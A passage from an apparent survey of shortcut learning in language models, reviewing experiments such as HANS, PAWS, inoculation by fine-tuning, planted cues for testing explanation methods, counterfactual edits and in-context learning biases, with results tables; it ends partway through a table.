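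A HANS score from a single run is therefore weak evidence about a type of model. The 0% on swapped subjects and objects in the original HANS study was one of many possible results, although a typical run still scored far below chance. Averages over several runs also differ between studies. For BERT-base trained on MNLI, they range from 52% to 63% on HANS as a whole, while MNLI accuracy is always about 84%. That spread is larger than the gain Tu and colleagues found from BERT-base to BERT-large, so scores from different studies are hard to compare.

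### Inoculation by fine-tuning

In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) proposed a way to find out why a model fails a challenge set. The researcher takes a model trained on the original dataset, trains it further on a small number of challenge examples, and tests it again on both datasets. The table gives the three outcomes and the tests on which Liu and colleagues observed them.

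| Result | Interpretation | Tests with this result |
|---|---|---|
| The model now does well on both sets | The original training data lacked such examples | Word overlap, negation |
| Neither score changes | The model cannot handle the phenomenon | Spelling errors, length mismatch |
| The score on the original set falls | The two sets conflict, for example in their labels or cues | Numerical reasoning, Adversarial SQuAD |

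The first five tests are "stress tests" that other researchers had made from MNLI. For example, the word-overlap test adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis. An NLI model called ESIM needed only 100 such examples, less than 0.03% of MNLI's training set, to close over 90% of the gap between its two scores. Liu and colleagues conclude that this test had exposed a gap in MNLI and not an inability of the model. (The test differs from HANS, since the added words reduce the overlap between the sentences.)

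Zhang and colleagues did something similar with PAWS, but they trained models on QQP together with nearly 12,000 PAWS-QQP pairs. This table shows the test accuracy of five models.

| Model | Trained on QQP | Trained on QQP and PAWS-QQP |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 29.0% | 30.0% |
| BiLSTM | 34.8% | 57.6% |
| Decomposable attention | 33.3% | 67.4% |
| DIIN | 32.8% | 83.8% |
| BERT-base | 33.5% | 85.0% |

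By the logic of inoculation, BERT had failed because it lacked training examples, and the bag-of-words model because it lacked the ability to do the task. The added training left BERT's accuracy on QQP unchanged at 90.5%. The intermediate scores are harder to interpret. The decomposable attention model ignores word order, and its 67.4% is about what it would get by always answering "no". On the Wikipedia part of PAWS, where 44.2% of pairs are paraphrases, the bag-of-words model scored 55.8% after training. Always answering "no" would give the same score if the test pairs have the same mix.

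Inoculation cannot separate all three explanations of a low score, because training on challenge examples teaches a model the missing rule and also makes it familiar with the style of the test sentences. Either change could raise its score.

The model may also have learned a new shortcut from the challenge examples. ESIM closed the whole gap on the numerical-reasoning test after 100 examples, but Liu and colleagues doubt that it had learned arithmetic. They found that three simple rules solve more than 80% of that test. For example, 35% of its hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those are neutral. In Adversarial SQuAD, a question-answering test, the misleading sentence is always the last one in the passage, so a model can learn to ignore it. In both cases, a drop in the score on the original data was a warning sign. Liu and colleagues add that researchers learn little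 from the method when most of the challenge examples have the same label.

### What a high score can mean

A model that does well after training on pairs built from templates may have learned the templates rather than the intended task. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates to MNLI, and most of the models then did very well on HANS. To see what BERT had learned, they repeated the training without some of the templates and tested it on the ones they had left out. BERT did well on sentences that begin with adverbs such as "certainly" and "probably", but it scored 0% on entailed passives. The training set still contained many non-entailed passives, and BERT had probably learned that a passive premise means "non-entailment".

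Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, tested this possibility more systematically by making the training and test examples differ in one respect at a time. They made templates from MNLI sentences, had crowdworkers fill the gaps and generated hypotheses by rule. One of their two datasets tests numerical reasoning, such as inferring that a marriage lasted more than 2 years if it lasted more than 7.

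BERT, trained on MNLI, scored 40% on this dataset. After training on more than 10,000 of its examples, BERT did well on held-out templates. Under the logic of inoculation, that improvement means the fault lay in MNLI. Rozen and colleagues then trained BERT only on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on numbers from 60 to 79 and from 200 to 299. Its accuracy stayed below 70% even after 20,000 examples and seemed to have stopped rising. They think BERT had mostly memorised pairs of numbers and which of the two is larger, and they conclude that the weakness lies in the model. This is a fair objection to the inoculation result, but it does not prove that BERT cannot learn to compare numbers. The training data contained only 20 different numbers, which makes memorising pairs an effective strategy, so the narrow range may itself have encouraged a shortcut.

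Their other dataset tests the relation between sentences such as "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him". On this dataset, BERT generalised well to verbs it had not seen in this training, but less well from simple sentences to complex ones. It had therefore learned more than a list of verbs, but not the full general rule. A single inoculation score would not have shown this difference.

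In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) used real sentences from MNLI to reduce the risk of teaching the model templates. They swapped each sentence's subject and object and labelled the result as not entailed by the original. For example, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" does not entail "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". They expected a few such pairs to help on many constructions if BERT already represented grammar but did not apply it to entailment. If BERT lacked those representations, it would have to learn each construction separately.

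Adding 1,215 training pairs raised BERT's mean accuracy on HANS's non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs from 28% to 73% and did not change its MNLI accuracy. On pairs with swapped subjects and objects, accuracy was 53% with 101 added pairs and 100% with 405. Accuracy also rose on constructions that were not in the added data, from 41% to 89% on prepositional phrases and from 33% to 83% on relative clauses. BERT had not seen the HANS templates for these constructions, so it cannot have got them right by memorising the templates.

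The added pairs also made BERT less accurate on entailed pairs, so some of the gain may come from a greater tendency to answer "non-entailment". That tendency did not extend to every construction, as BERT still scored only 13% on non-entailed passives. Min and colleagues suggest that BERT may not represent passives well enough for a small amount of training to help. Their results therefore support missing training examples as the main cause of BERT's errors on most constructions, and a weakness in the model as the cause of its errors on passives.

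A model can also score higher on HANS just by answering "non-entailment" more readily. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025), GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, received both sentences along with diagrams of their meaning written out as text. Its accuracy rose from 82% to 87% on HANS but fell from 91% to 75% on MNLI. The diagrams exaggerated small differences between the sentences, which led the model to reject entailment too often. This tendency helped on HANS, where the two sentences in every pair look alike. Researchers should therefore check accuracy on entailed and non-entailed pairs separately, and on an ordinary benchmark as well.

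Transfer to a different challenge set is a stronger test of success. After training with HANS-like pairs, BERT improved much more on another team's short comparative sentences with high word overlap ("the cat is not more nasty than the dog") than on the long ones, where the gain was modest. McCoy and colleagues think this is because most HANS sentences are short. When Zhang and colleagues trained DIIN on QQP and PAWS-QQP, its score on the Wikipedia pairs in PAWS rose from 46.0 to 70.5 out of 100. Training on the Wikipedia pairs themselves gave 92.9. Both models learned something that carries over to new sentences, but part of their success was specific to the set they had trained on.

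### Results from 2025 and 2026

The 2019 and 2020 scores are for models that are now old, but researchers still use both datasets. Zhang and Pavlick used HANS to measure how much Llama 2 relies on word overlap, and *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (2026) uses it to test models trained to imitate larger ones.

BERT-base still fails in the same way, averaging 52% on HANS and answering "entailment" on 94.7% of the pairs in Min, Yang and Wein's ten runs. Newer models do better but often show the same imbalance. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports these results for two models under a method it calls "Prompt".

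| Model | MNLI | HANS, all | HANS, entailed | HANS, non-entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.7% | 70.6% | 98.9% | 42.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92.8% | 71.5% | 99.5% | 43.4% |

Both models are more accurate on MNLI than RoBERTa-large was in 2020, but less accurate on HANS. They labeled more than half of the non-entailed pairs "entailment", a strong bias that the overall score of about 71% does not show. Both models are small by 2026 standards, and GPT-4o's 82% is already much higher, so these results may not be typical of the strongest current models.

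*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) compares HANS and PAWS results for seven models from the OPT and OLMo 2 families, each trained on only 32 examples from SNLI. The models scored between 50% and 57% on HANS and between 51% and 57% on PAWS, where chance is 50%. For most of them, these scores provide little evidence about shortcuts, because the models had not learned the original task well either. OLMo 2 13B, for example, scored 53% on SNLI. The result for the 13-billion-parameter OPT model is more informative, because it reached 83% on SNLI but only 57% on HANS and 53% on PAWS. Most of what it had learned from the 32 examples therefore did not carry over to either challenge set.

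## Shortcuts planted or broken inside natural text

Researchers can use real sentences instead of generating them, and control only the correlation between a cue and the label. They do this by selecting examples, inserting a cue, or editing examples so that the correct label changes. The table gives an invented example of each method.

| Method | Example | What the researcher controls | What the researcher gives up |
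|---|---|---|---|
| Select | Keep "lovely ambiance, great food" and remove "lovely ambiance, awful food" | How often the cue goes with each label | Control over whatever else goes with the cue |
| Insert | Put a chosen actor's name into negative film reviews | The cue, its frequency and its reliability | Some of the text's naturalness |
| Edit | Change "eating" to "drinking" so that a hypothesis becomes false | Which words change the label | Coverage of the words nobody edited |

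### Selecting examples

The restaurant reviews with the planted ambiance shortcut, mentioned earlier, come from CEBaB, a public dataset. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* kept positive reviews that mention ambiance and negative reviews that do not. This left 4,038 training examples, and half of them were used to teach models the shortcut. The 4,279 reviews that broke the pattern became the test set. If the two sets include every eligible review, the rule "ambiance means positive" would have been right for only 49% of reviews before filtering.

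The test set contains negative reviews that mention ambiance and positive reviews that do not. These positive reviews are target-only examples, which most of the experiments with generated sentences had to leave out.

Selection leaves the wording of every review intact, but it may create more than one correlation. Reviews that mention ambiance probably also contain words such as "music" and "decor", and they may be longer or describe more expensive restaurants. When the experimenters remove the negative reviews that mention ambiance, all these properties become better predictors of positive sentiment. The test set consists of the removed reviews, so the same properties are misleading there, and a model that fails the test could be relying on any of them. To single out ambiance, a researcher would have to delete the mention of it and leave the rest of the review alone.

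The experimenters used the filtered reviews to test whether consistency training strengthens a shortcut that a model already uses. Consistency training trains a model to give similar answers across related prompts or repeated samples. Reliance on the ambiance pattern fell in 50% of 173 runs, so there was no consistent effect in either direction. The experimenters had excluded runs in which the first round of training failed to produce the shortcut, so the result does not measure how readily models learn it.

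A researcher can avoid some of the unwanted correlations by joining separate texts at random. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, did this with beer reviews. The task was to predict the rating of a beer's palate (how it feels in the mouth). They joined each palate review to a passage about either aroma or appearance, chosen without regard to that passage's own rating. The probability of adding an aroma passage rose from 0% for the lowest palate rating to 100% for the highest. BERT's macro F1 (the average F1 over the labels) was 0.79 on test reviews with the same pattern and 0.66 when the pattern was reversed. People wrote both parts of each text, and the random choice means that only the added passage's topic carries information about the palate. But the result is two reviews placed side by side, which few people would write.

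### Inserting a cue to test explanations

Inserting a cue gives researchers a known right answer for testing explanation methods that score each word of an input by its importance to the model's decision. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows why such tests are necessary by applying four common methods to one film review and one BERT model. One method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth put it in between. Nobody could tell which method was right, because nobody knew which words BERT had used.

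Their solution was to plant the answer:

1. Copy some texts from a real dataset and insert new tokens, "#0" or "#1", at random positions. Label each copy according to its token, whatever the text says.
2. Add these copies to the original data, making the dataset 20% larger, and train a model on the mixture.
3. Test the model on texts whose labels depend only on the tokens, and compare it with a model trained on the original data.
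4. Rank the words of each text with every explanation method, and count how many planted tokens reach the top.

The third step is to verify that the model uses the cue. Models trained on the mixtures scored at least 99.7% on the planted test sets, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. Training on the mixtures lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 points, so these models had learned the shortcut alongside the real task.

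Bastings and colleagues planted three kinds of cue. In the simplest, one token determines the label. In the second, a token determines the label only if another special token is also present. In the third, both "#0" and "#1" appear, and their order determines the label. The table gives the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top for IMDb film reviews. Each cell lists the figures for the three cues in the order described here.

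| Method | How it scores a word | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | How strongly the output responds to small changes in the word's vector | 0.99 / 0.87 / 0.96 | 1.00 / 0.50 / 0.52 |
| Gradient times input | The gradient multiplied by the word's vector | 0.59 / 0.35 / 0.50 | 1.00 / 0.35 / 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients averaged along a path from a masked text to the real one | 0.99 / 0.62 / 0.61 | 1.00 / 0.71 / 0.79 |
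| LIME | A simple model fitted to the outputs after masking random words | 0.99 / 0.77 / 0.71 | 1.00 / 0.66 / 0.80 |

No method was best for both models. Gradient length found nearly all the planted tokens for BERT, but only about half the tokens in the two-token cues for the LSTM. Testing only single tokens would also have been misleading, because all four methods found them perfectly for the LSTM. Each figure comes from one training run, so small differences mean little, but many of the gaps are large.

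The cues in this study are unusually easy to learn because the tokens occur nowhere else in the language and perfectly predict the label in the planted examples. Bastings and colleagues worried that a model might treat texts containing them as a separate kind of input, so for the two-token cues they also inserted one of the tokens into ordinary training texts without changing the labels. This makes the token less distinctive, but a meaningless symbol in a film review is still unlike most real cues.

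### Tracing a cue through a model

Actors' names are a more natural cue because film reviews often mention them. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) took extracts of about two sentences from IMDb reviews and replaced the actors named in some of them. One actor, labelled "Good", appeared only in positive training reviews, and another, "Bad", only in negative ones. The cue appeared in only 72 of 24,862 training reviews (about 0.3%). They trained GPT-2 to classify the reviews and tested it on the same extracts with different names.

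| Correct label | With the "Good" actor | With the original actor | With the "Bad" actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

The misleading name lowered accuracy by 33 points on average. When the cue was in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review with a misleading name. In another test, each actor appeared in 0.1% of the reviews (about 25), and only 80% of those had the actor's usual label. Misleading names still lowered accuracy by 4 points. A cue can therefore affect a model even if it is rare and sometimes wrong, as many cues in natural benchmarks are.

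Because Eshuijs and colleagues knew the cue, they could trace its effect inside the model. They ran GPT-2 on a positive review containing the "Bad" actor's name, then on the same review with a random name of the same length and gender. They then repeated the first run but replaced the output of one internal component with its output from the second run. If the model's preference between the two labels changed, that component had carried some of the name's effect.

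Most of the direct effect passed through a few attention heads in the late layers. Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another. The main head gave more weight to the planted name than to random names and pushed the answer towards the name's usual label. It drew on information that earlier layers, especially the first, had added at the name's position. Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that the model begins to settle on a label before it has processed the whole review.

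This pathway explains only part of the effect. When the researchers copied it from a run with the "Bad" actor into a run with a random name, they reproduced a little over half of the accuracy loss on positive reviews and 69% of the gain on negative ones. Disabling the heads had a larger effect. The average loss from misleading names fell from 30 points to 6, while accuracy with the original names changed by less than a point. This is strong evidence that the heads matter for this cue in GPT-2, though other cues may use other pathways.

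### Are planted cues too easy?

Inserted cues may be easier for a model to learn than the ones in natural data. Zhou and colleagues make this objection to studies that add particular letters, punctuation marks or words to the start or end of a text, calling such cues "easy to detect and unlikely to affect sophisticated LLMs". To test subtler ones, they planted several kinds of cue in the same datasets. Some were still insertions, such as the word "honestly", any of 15 phrases with a similar meaning, or an opening sentence that names a country or a city. For style cues, Llama 2 70B rewrote texts in formal or casual language, or in the manner of Shakespeare or Hemingway.

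The cue became more likely as the rating or emotion became stronger, and the researchers reversed this pattern in a second test set. The next table gives the drop in macro F1 from the first test set to the second on GoEmotions, a collection of short texts labelled by emotion.

| Cue | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Any of 15 similar phrases | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
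| Country or city | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Formal or casual style | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Shakespeare or Hemingway | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

These results partly support the objection. The Llama models largely ignored the country and city names but relied heavily on style, so a test using only the names would have made them look robust. On Yelp reviews, however, the single word "honestly" lowered Llama 2 13B's macro F1 by 0.56. No other cue in the study lowered any Llama model's score as much. The two style cues lowered Llama 2 7B's score on the same reviews by only 0.03 and 0.05. Larger models can therefore be misled by simple insertions and are not always misled by subtle cues.

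A cue that is hard for people to notice may still be easy for a model to extract. Style, for example, affects nearly every word of a text, while the word "honestly" occurs once. Measuring how easily models extract planted and natural cues, as Lovering and colleagues did for generated sentences, would test this objection better than judging by eye which cues look realistic.

### Editing examples to change the label

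Editing can break a correlation even if nobody has identified it, whereas selection and insertion create one. The editor makes a small change to an example so that its correct label changes. In 2020, Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets, in which experts edit test examples this way. The same year, Divyansh Kaushik, Eduard Hovy and Zachary Lipton had crowdworkers edit training examples and called the result counterfactually augmented data. The word swaps in PAWS are similar, but a program makes them.

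Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain the method with a premise about a lady and her two children, who are eating a pizza. The hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" is entailed. If an editor changes "eating" to "drinking", it becomes a contradiction. In this pair, every other word occurs once with each label, so none of them alone can predict the label. If "near" had been a spurious cue in the original data, the pair would weaken its correlation with the label, even though the editor never thought about that word.

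The word "two" also occurs once with each label, so the edited pair gives a model no reason to attend to it. But the model should attend to it, because changing "two" to "three" would make the hypothesis false too. Joshi and He call a feature robust if its relation to the label stays the same in new data. The edit identifies the verb as robust, but it makes the number look as irrelevant as "near".

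They show the same effect in a simple linear model. The label *y* is 1 or −1. Each example has robust features with mean *y***μ**ᵣ and spurious features with mean *y***μ**ₛ. A model fitted to ordinary data by least squares gives weight to both. An ideal edit moves the robust features to the mean for the opposite label and leaves the spurious features unchanged. Across the original and edited examples, the spurious features no longer correlate with the label, and their weight falls to zero. If editors change only some of the robust features, the weight of the unchanged ones also falls to zero.

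Incomplete edits can therefore do more harm than good. Suppose all the features have a variance of 1, **μ**ᵣ and **μ**ₛ both have length 1, and the edited features account for a share *a* of the squared length of **μ**ᵣ. The test data are examples in which the spurious features no longer predict the label. The error is the mean squared difference between a model's predictions and those of the ideal model, which uses only robust features:

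Error without edits = 1/6

Error with incomplete edits = (1 − *a*) / (2(1 + *a*))

With *a* = 0.2, the second error is 0.33, twice the first. The two are equal at *a* = 0.5, so the edits help only if they cover more than half of the robust signal by this measure. (Joshi and He state a higher threshold, about 0.77, but the assumptions they list lead to 0.5.)

To look for this effect in real data, they sorted the crowdworkers' edits of SNLI by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time. Each training set had 700 original examples and their 700 edited versions. They trained the comparison model on 1,400 ordinary SNLI examples. The table gives accuracy on four types of edited test example, averaged over five runs.

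| Training data | Words replaced | Words inserted | Quantifier changed | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Edits that replace words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Edits that insert words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Edits that replace phrases | 77.1% | 76.4% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Training on edits that replace or insert words helped on the same type of edit but usually hurt on others. Across all the types Joshi and He tested, training on edited data did worse than training on ordinary SNLI in 11 of the 15 cases where the training and test edits were of different types. Edits that replace phrases carried over best to other types, probably because that broad category includes much of what the others do.

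Editing worked much better in the same experiment on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Edited data did worse than ordinary data in only two of 12 such cases. This may be because only 683 of the 9,427 BoolQ training examples came from the edited data, while half of each SNLI set consisted of edited versions. The remaining BoolQ examples could still teach the model about features that nobody had edited. This fits the linear model and suggests that edits are safer as a small addition to ordinary data than as a large part of a training set.

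Joshi and He found that accuracy on MNLI rose as they included more types of edit in a training set fixed at 1,400 examples. But RoBERTa, the stronger model, did worse when trained on the crowdworkers' edits as a whole than on ordinary data. It scored 70.0% on MNLI after training on edited SNLI data and 73.8% after training on the same amount of ordinary SNLI data. BERT scored about the same with both, at 60.2% with edited data and 59.7% with ordinary data.

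Editors have habits, just as the original writers of SNLI's hypotheses did. Adding "not" is an easy way to turn an entailment into a contradiction, and negation words appear with contradictions even more often in the edited data than in ordinary SNLI. Joshi and He tested models on MNLI pairs that have a negation word in the hypothesis but are not contradictions. Accuracy was 63.3% after ordinary training and 55.7% after training on edited data. Editing also strengthened another of the best-known spurious correlations in NLI, between high word overlap and entailment.

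Incomplete coverage also limits contrast sets, because a model could answer every edited pair correctly and still ignore a feature that no expert thought to change. However, the experts' edits cannot distort what a model learns if they are only in the test set.

Joshi and He suggest that language models could write more varied edits, which people would then label. Language models already write edits meant to keep the label, such as UNMASK's, which remove a cue, and Zhou and colleagues' style changes, which add one. The main risk is that the rewriting changes the correct label. Zhou and colleagues inspected a sample and had GPT-4o rate the quality of the rewritten texts, but they concede that the correct labels of reviews with middling ratings may have changed. They also had trouble setting a length limit, because a low one cut long texts short and a high one let Llama 2 add irrelevant material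 to short texts.

### From a planted shortcut to one already in the data

A planted shortcut can also help researchers look for a natural one. Shaib and colleagues taught models to associate sentence structure with subject area and recorded how this affected the models' answers. They then looked for similar effects in models trained on existing instruction data.

For the first step, Shaib and colleagues used the pairs of Wikipedia names mentioned earlier, such as Paris and France. The pairs covered 17 relations, including country, author and genre, in four subject areas. Each relation had its own sentence template, defined as a sequence of parts of speech. They fine-tuned six versions of OLMo 2 on 21,606 sentences made from these pairs and templates, then tested the models with reworded templates. They also combined pairs from one subject area with templates from another. The table gives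 the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions. The example wordings are for the country relation, and the correct continuation is "France".

| Version of the template | Example | Usual template | Template from another area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Synonyms | Paris is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to | 0.91 | 0.43 |
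| Antonyms | Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Random words, same parts of speech | Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | A fundamental association exists between Paris and | 0.75 | 0.63 |

Averaged over the six models, accuracy with the exact wording was 0.93 for the usual template and 0.42 for a template from another area. The difference matches the "mean 0.51" in the paper's abstract, which is easily mistaken for an accuracy.

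The templates clearly affected the models' answers, but the evidence that sentence structure was responsible is weaker. If structure alone were enough, accuracy should have stayed high with random words in the same grammatical pattern, but it was between 0.07 and 0.28 for all six models. Shaib and colleagues take the high scores with antonyms as a sign that structure can override meaning, but that sentence may not have reversed the meaning, because to "lack a detachment" from France is roughly to be attached to it.

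It is also unclear whether the models were wrong to follow the template. The wording was deliberately neutral, so in training the template was often the best indication of which relation the answer should express. It is therefore doubtful whether the template was a spurious feature. One template, for example, had always appeared in training with answers that gave the type of thing something is. A test sentence using it began "There is a fundamental association linking Catalonia with its corresponding", and the model continued with "province". The expected answer was "Spain", but nothing in the sentence indicates that the answer should be a country.

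In the second step, Shaib and colleagues examined FlanV2, a collection of instruction data combining existing datasets with fixed templates. Because they could not easily determine which templates a model had seen with which inputs, they counted a template as familiar for a given input if the model answered correctly with the template's exact wording, and as unfamiliar otherwise. They then tested reworded versions of both groups. The next table shows accuracy on Sentiment140, a set of tweets labelled by sentiment.

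| Model | Synonyms, familiar | Synonyms, unfamiliar | Antonyms, familiar | Antonyms, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.22 |

Three of the four models did much worse with synonyms of unfamiliar templates, as in the first step. But the way the researchers formed the groups could produce this gap by itself, because changing a few words often doesn't change whether a prompt works. Any model sensitive to wording could show the same gap, even if it doesn't associate sentence structure with a subject.

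The detailed results don't match the first step well either. OLMo 2 is the only one of the four models known to have trained on these data. After the planted training, it did as well with antonyms as with synonyms. On the tweets, however, its accuracy with familiar templates fell from 0.85 with synonyms to 0.46 with antonyms and 0.15 with random words. By Shaib and colleagues' own classification, this looks more like an association between particular words and a task than one between sentence structure and a task. Some groups may also be very small, since GPT-4o-mini's scores with familiar templates on the tweets are all multiples of one eighth, which would be consistent with only eight test items.

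Both steps show that changing the template can lower accuracy, but the second does not establish that models learned the planted kind of shortcut from existing data. A stronger test would identify familiar templates by counting how often each one appears in the training data. This should be possible for OLMo 2 because its instruction data are public.

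## Testing models that are prompted, not fine-tuned

Many language models now receive a task as a prompt and answer without further training. The prompt may include a few solved examples, called demonstrations. Researchers use the term in-context learning for when a model picks up a task from demonstrations without a change to its weights.

Prompting gives researchers much less control than they had in the earlier experiments. A prompted model learned whatever it knows about entailment from pre-training text and instruction data that the researchers did not choose and often cannot inspect, so the counterexample rate is unknown. The model may also have seen the public test items and their labels.

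Researchers call that exposure contamination. It can explain a high score because a model can remember an answer without using either the target feature or a shortcut. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, reports that DeepSeek models and GPT-4o scored sharply lower on programming problems published after certain release or training cutoff dates. This suggests that the models had seen some of the older problems, though the newer ones may also have been harder. Filters that search training text for copies of test items can't rule out contamination, because they miss paraphrases. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, recommend that researchers identify such threats systematically and justify their choice of model.

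### Demonstrations that fit two rules

Researchers can still plant a shortcut in the prompt. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) used prompts with 16 demonstrations in which two features always predicted the same label. For example, every review labelled 1 was a positive film review, and every review labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review. The model then had to label a positive restaurant review, where answering 1 meant it had followed sentiment and answering 0 meant it had followed topic.

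For a feature *h* and a model that gives the answer *f*(*x*), the measure is the share of the *N* test examples on which they agree:

*h*-accuracy = (1/*N*) Σ 1[*f*(*x*) = *h*(*x*)]

The two features disagree on every test example, so their accuracies add up to 1, and 0.5 means no overall preference. Si and colleagues used 1,200 test examples and three sets of demonstrations for each pair of features. They ran the tests in January 2023 on two versions of GPT-3, davinci and text-davinci-002. The second had also been trained to follow written instructions (instruction tuning).

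Both versions followed sentiment much more often than cues such as length or the word "food". They differed on MNLI, where the choice was between the dataset's own label (entailment or not) and another feature. The table shows how often each version followed the other feature.

| Competing feature | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Genre (government or telephone) | 89.1% | 39.5% |
| Genre (government or fiction) | 87.9% | 28.7% |
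| Word overlap | 69.5% | 39.2% |
| Length of the hypothesis | 52.3% | 27.3% |
| Negation in the hypothesis | 41.9% | 34.7% |

Si and colleagues conclude that davinci tends to prefer shallow features on this task. The word-overlap result supports this conclusion. However, davinci's strongest preference was for genre, a content feature, and it leaned towards entailment over negation. The main GPT-3 experiments also lacked control tasks like those in MSGS, so davinci may have followed overlap because it could not judge entailment from a prompt at all.

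Replacing half of the demonstrations with ones that broke the tie, by fitting only the dataset's own label, had a limited effect. Averaged over the tasks other than sentiment, accuracy on that label rose from 39.5% to 52.4% for davinci and from 59.1% to 68.5% for text-davinci-002. A written instruction helped text-davinci-002 more, with a gain of 12.2 points, but davinci gained only 1.6. When the researchers tried to make text-davinci-002 follow word overlap instead, eight tie-breaking demonstrations raised its use of overlap only from 39.2% to 51.9%.

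Si and colleagues suggest that in-context learning may work partly because the model recognises a task it already knows, instead of learning the rule from the demonstrations. Instruction tuning may have exposed text-davinci-002 to tasks like these. If so, its preference for entailment comes from earlier training that nobody outside the company can examine, and the prompt mainly triggered what the model had already learned.

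Syntax allows a similar test. Suppose the demonstrations turn statements such as "The dog is barking" into questions such as "Is the dog barking?". These examples fit both the rule "move the first 'is' to the front" and the grammatical rule, which moves the "is" of the main clause. The rules give different results for "The dog that is small is barking". Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, used sentence transformations and an NLI task to test whether prompted models rely on syntax or on superficial rules. They found large differences among models from the GPT, PaLM and Llama 2 families, so a result for one prompted model is weak evidence about another.

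Surface features still affect newer models. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025), in *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, tested seven models from the Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families on five NLI datasets containing metaphors. They also had a language model rewrite the metaphorical sentences in literal language. After the rewriting, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5 72B, prompted to reason step by step, fell from 92.1% to 85.9%, though it should have risen if metaphor were the main difficulty.

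Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri conclude that word overlap and sentence length matter more than metaphor. Four of the datasets were made by swapping words in existing sentences, which leaves much of the wording shared. Fully rewriting the sentences removes some of that overlap. Qwen2.5 72B lost less than two points on the one dataset made differently. But the rewriting may also have changed some meanings while the labels stayed the same. On one dataset, rewriting raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 76.2% to 81.6%.

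Word overlap also affects the models' internal representations. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, compared the vectors that Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 produce for a sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a sentence that shares many of its words but differs in meaning. Shared words made the vectors more similar even when the meanings differed. This effect weakened in the later layers but never disappeared. The experiment shows that overlap remains easy to extract from the vectors, but not whether a prompted model bases its answers on it.

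### Deleting the words a reader needs

Researchers can change a model's test inputs even when they cannot control what it has learned. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted whole classes of words from test items and measured how well models still performed. Talman and others had done this with fine-tuned models in 2021 and 2022. Those models stayed fairly accurate on MNLI after the nouns were deleted, although people found many of the resulting items hard or impossible to label.

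A program first tags each word with its part of speech. Removing the nouns turns the hypothesis "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" into "A is not taking for any of her". Keeping only nouns and verbs gives "woman is taking money sticks". Only the first version keeps the negation cue "not".

Models start from different accuracies, so the researchers calculated the share of above-chance performance that each one kept:

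*R* = 100 × (*s*ₚ − *c*) / (*s* − *c*)

Here *s* is accuracy on the intact items, *s*ₚ is accuracy after the deletion, and *c* is the accuracy of guessing. Fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 87.8% on MNLI and 72.8% with the nouns deleted, and guessing among three labels gives 33.3%. *R* is therefore (72.8 − 33.3)/(87.8 − 33.3), or 72%.

Some prompted models also gave a single answer more often when the text was damaged. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave its most frequent answer to 52% of the intact MNLI items and 87% of the items with nouns removed. Measured by raw accuracy, it kept only 22% of its above-chance performance when the nouns were removed. To correct for this tendency, the researchers subtracted each answer's average score over all items from its score on each item. After the correction, DeepSeek kept 49% of its above-chance performance. The table uses corrected scores for the prompted models except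 Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7, whose answer scores were unavailable.

| Model | MNLI, intact | MNLI, share kept without nouns | ANLI, intact | ANLI, share kept without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8% | 72% | 56.1% | 24% |
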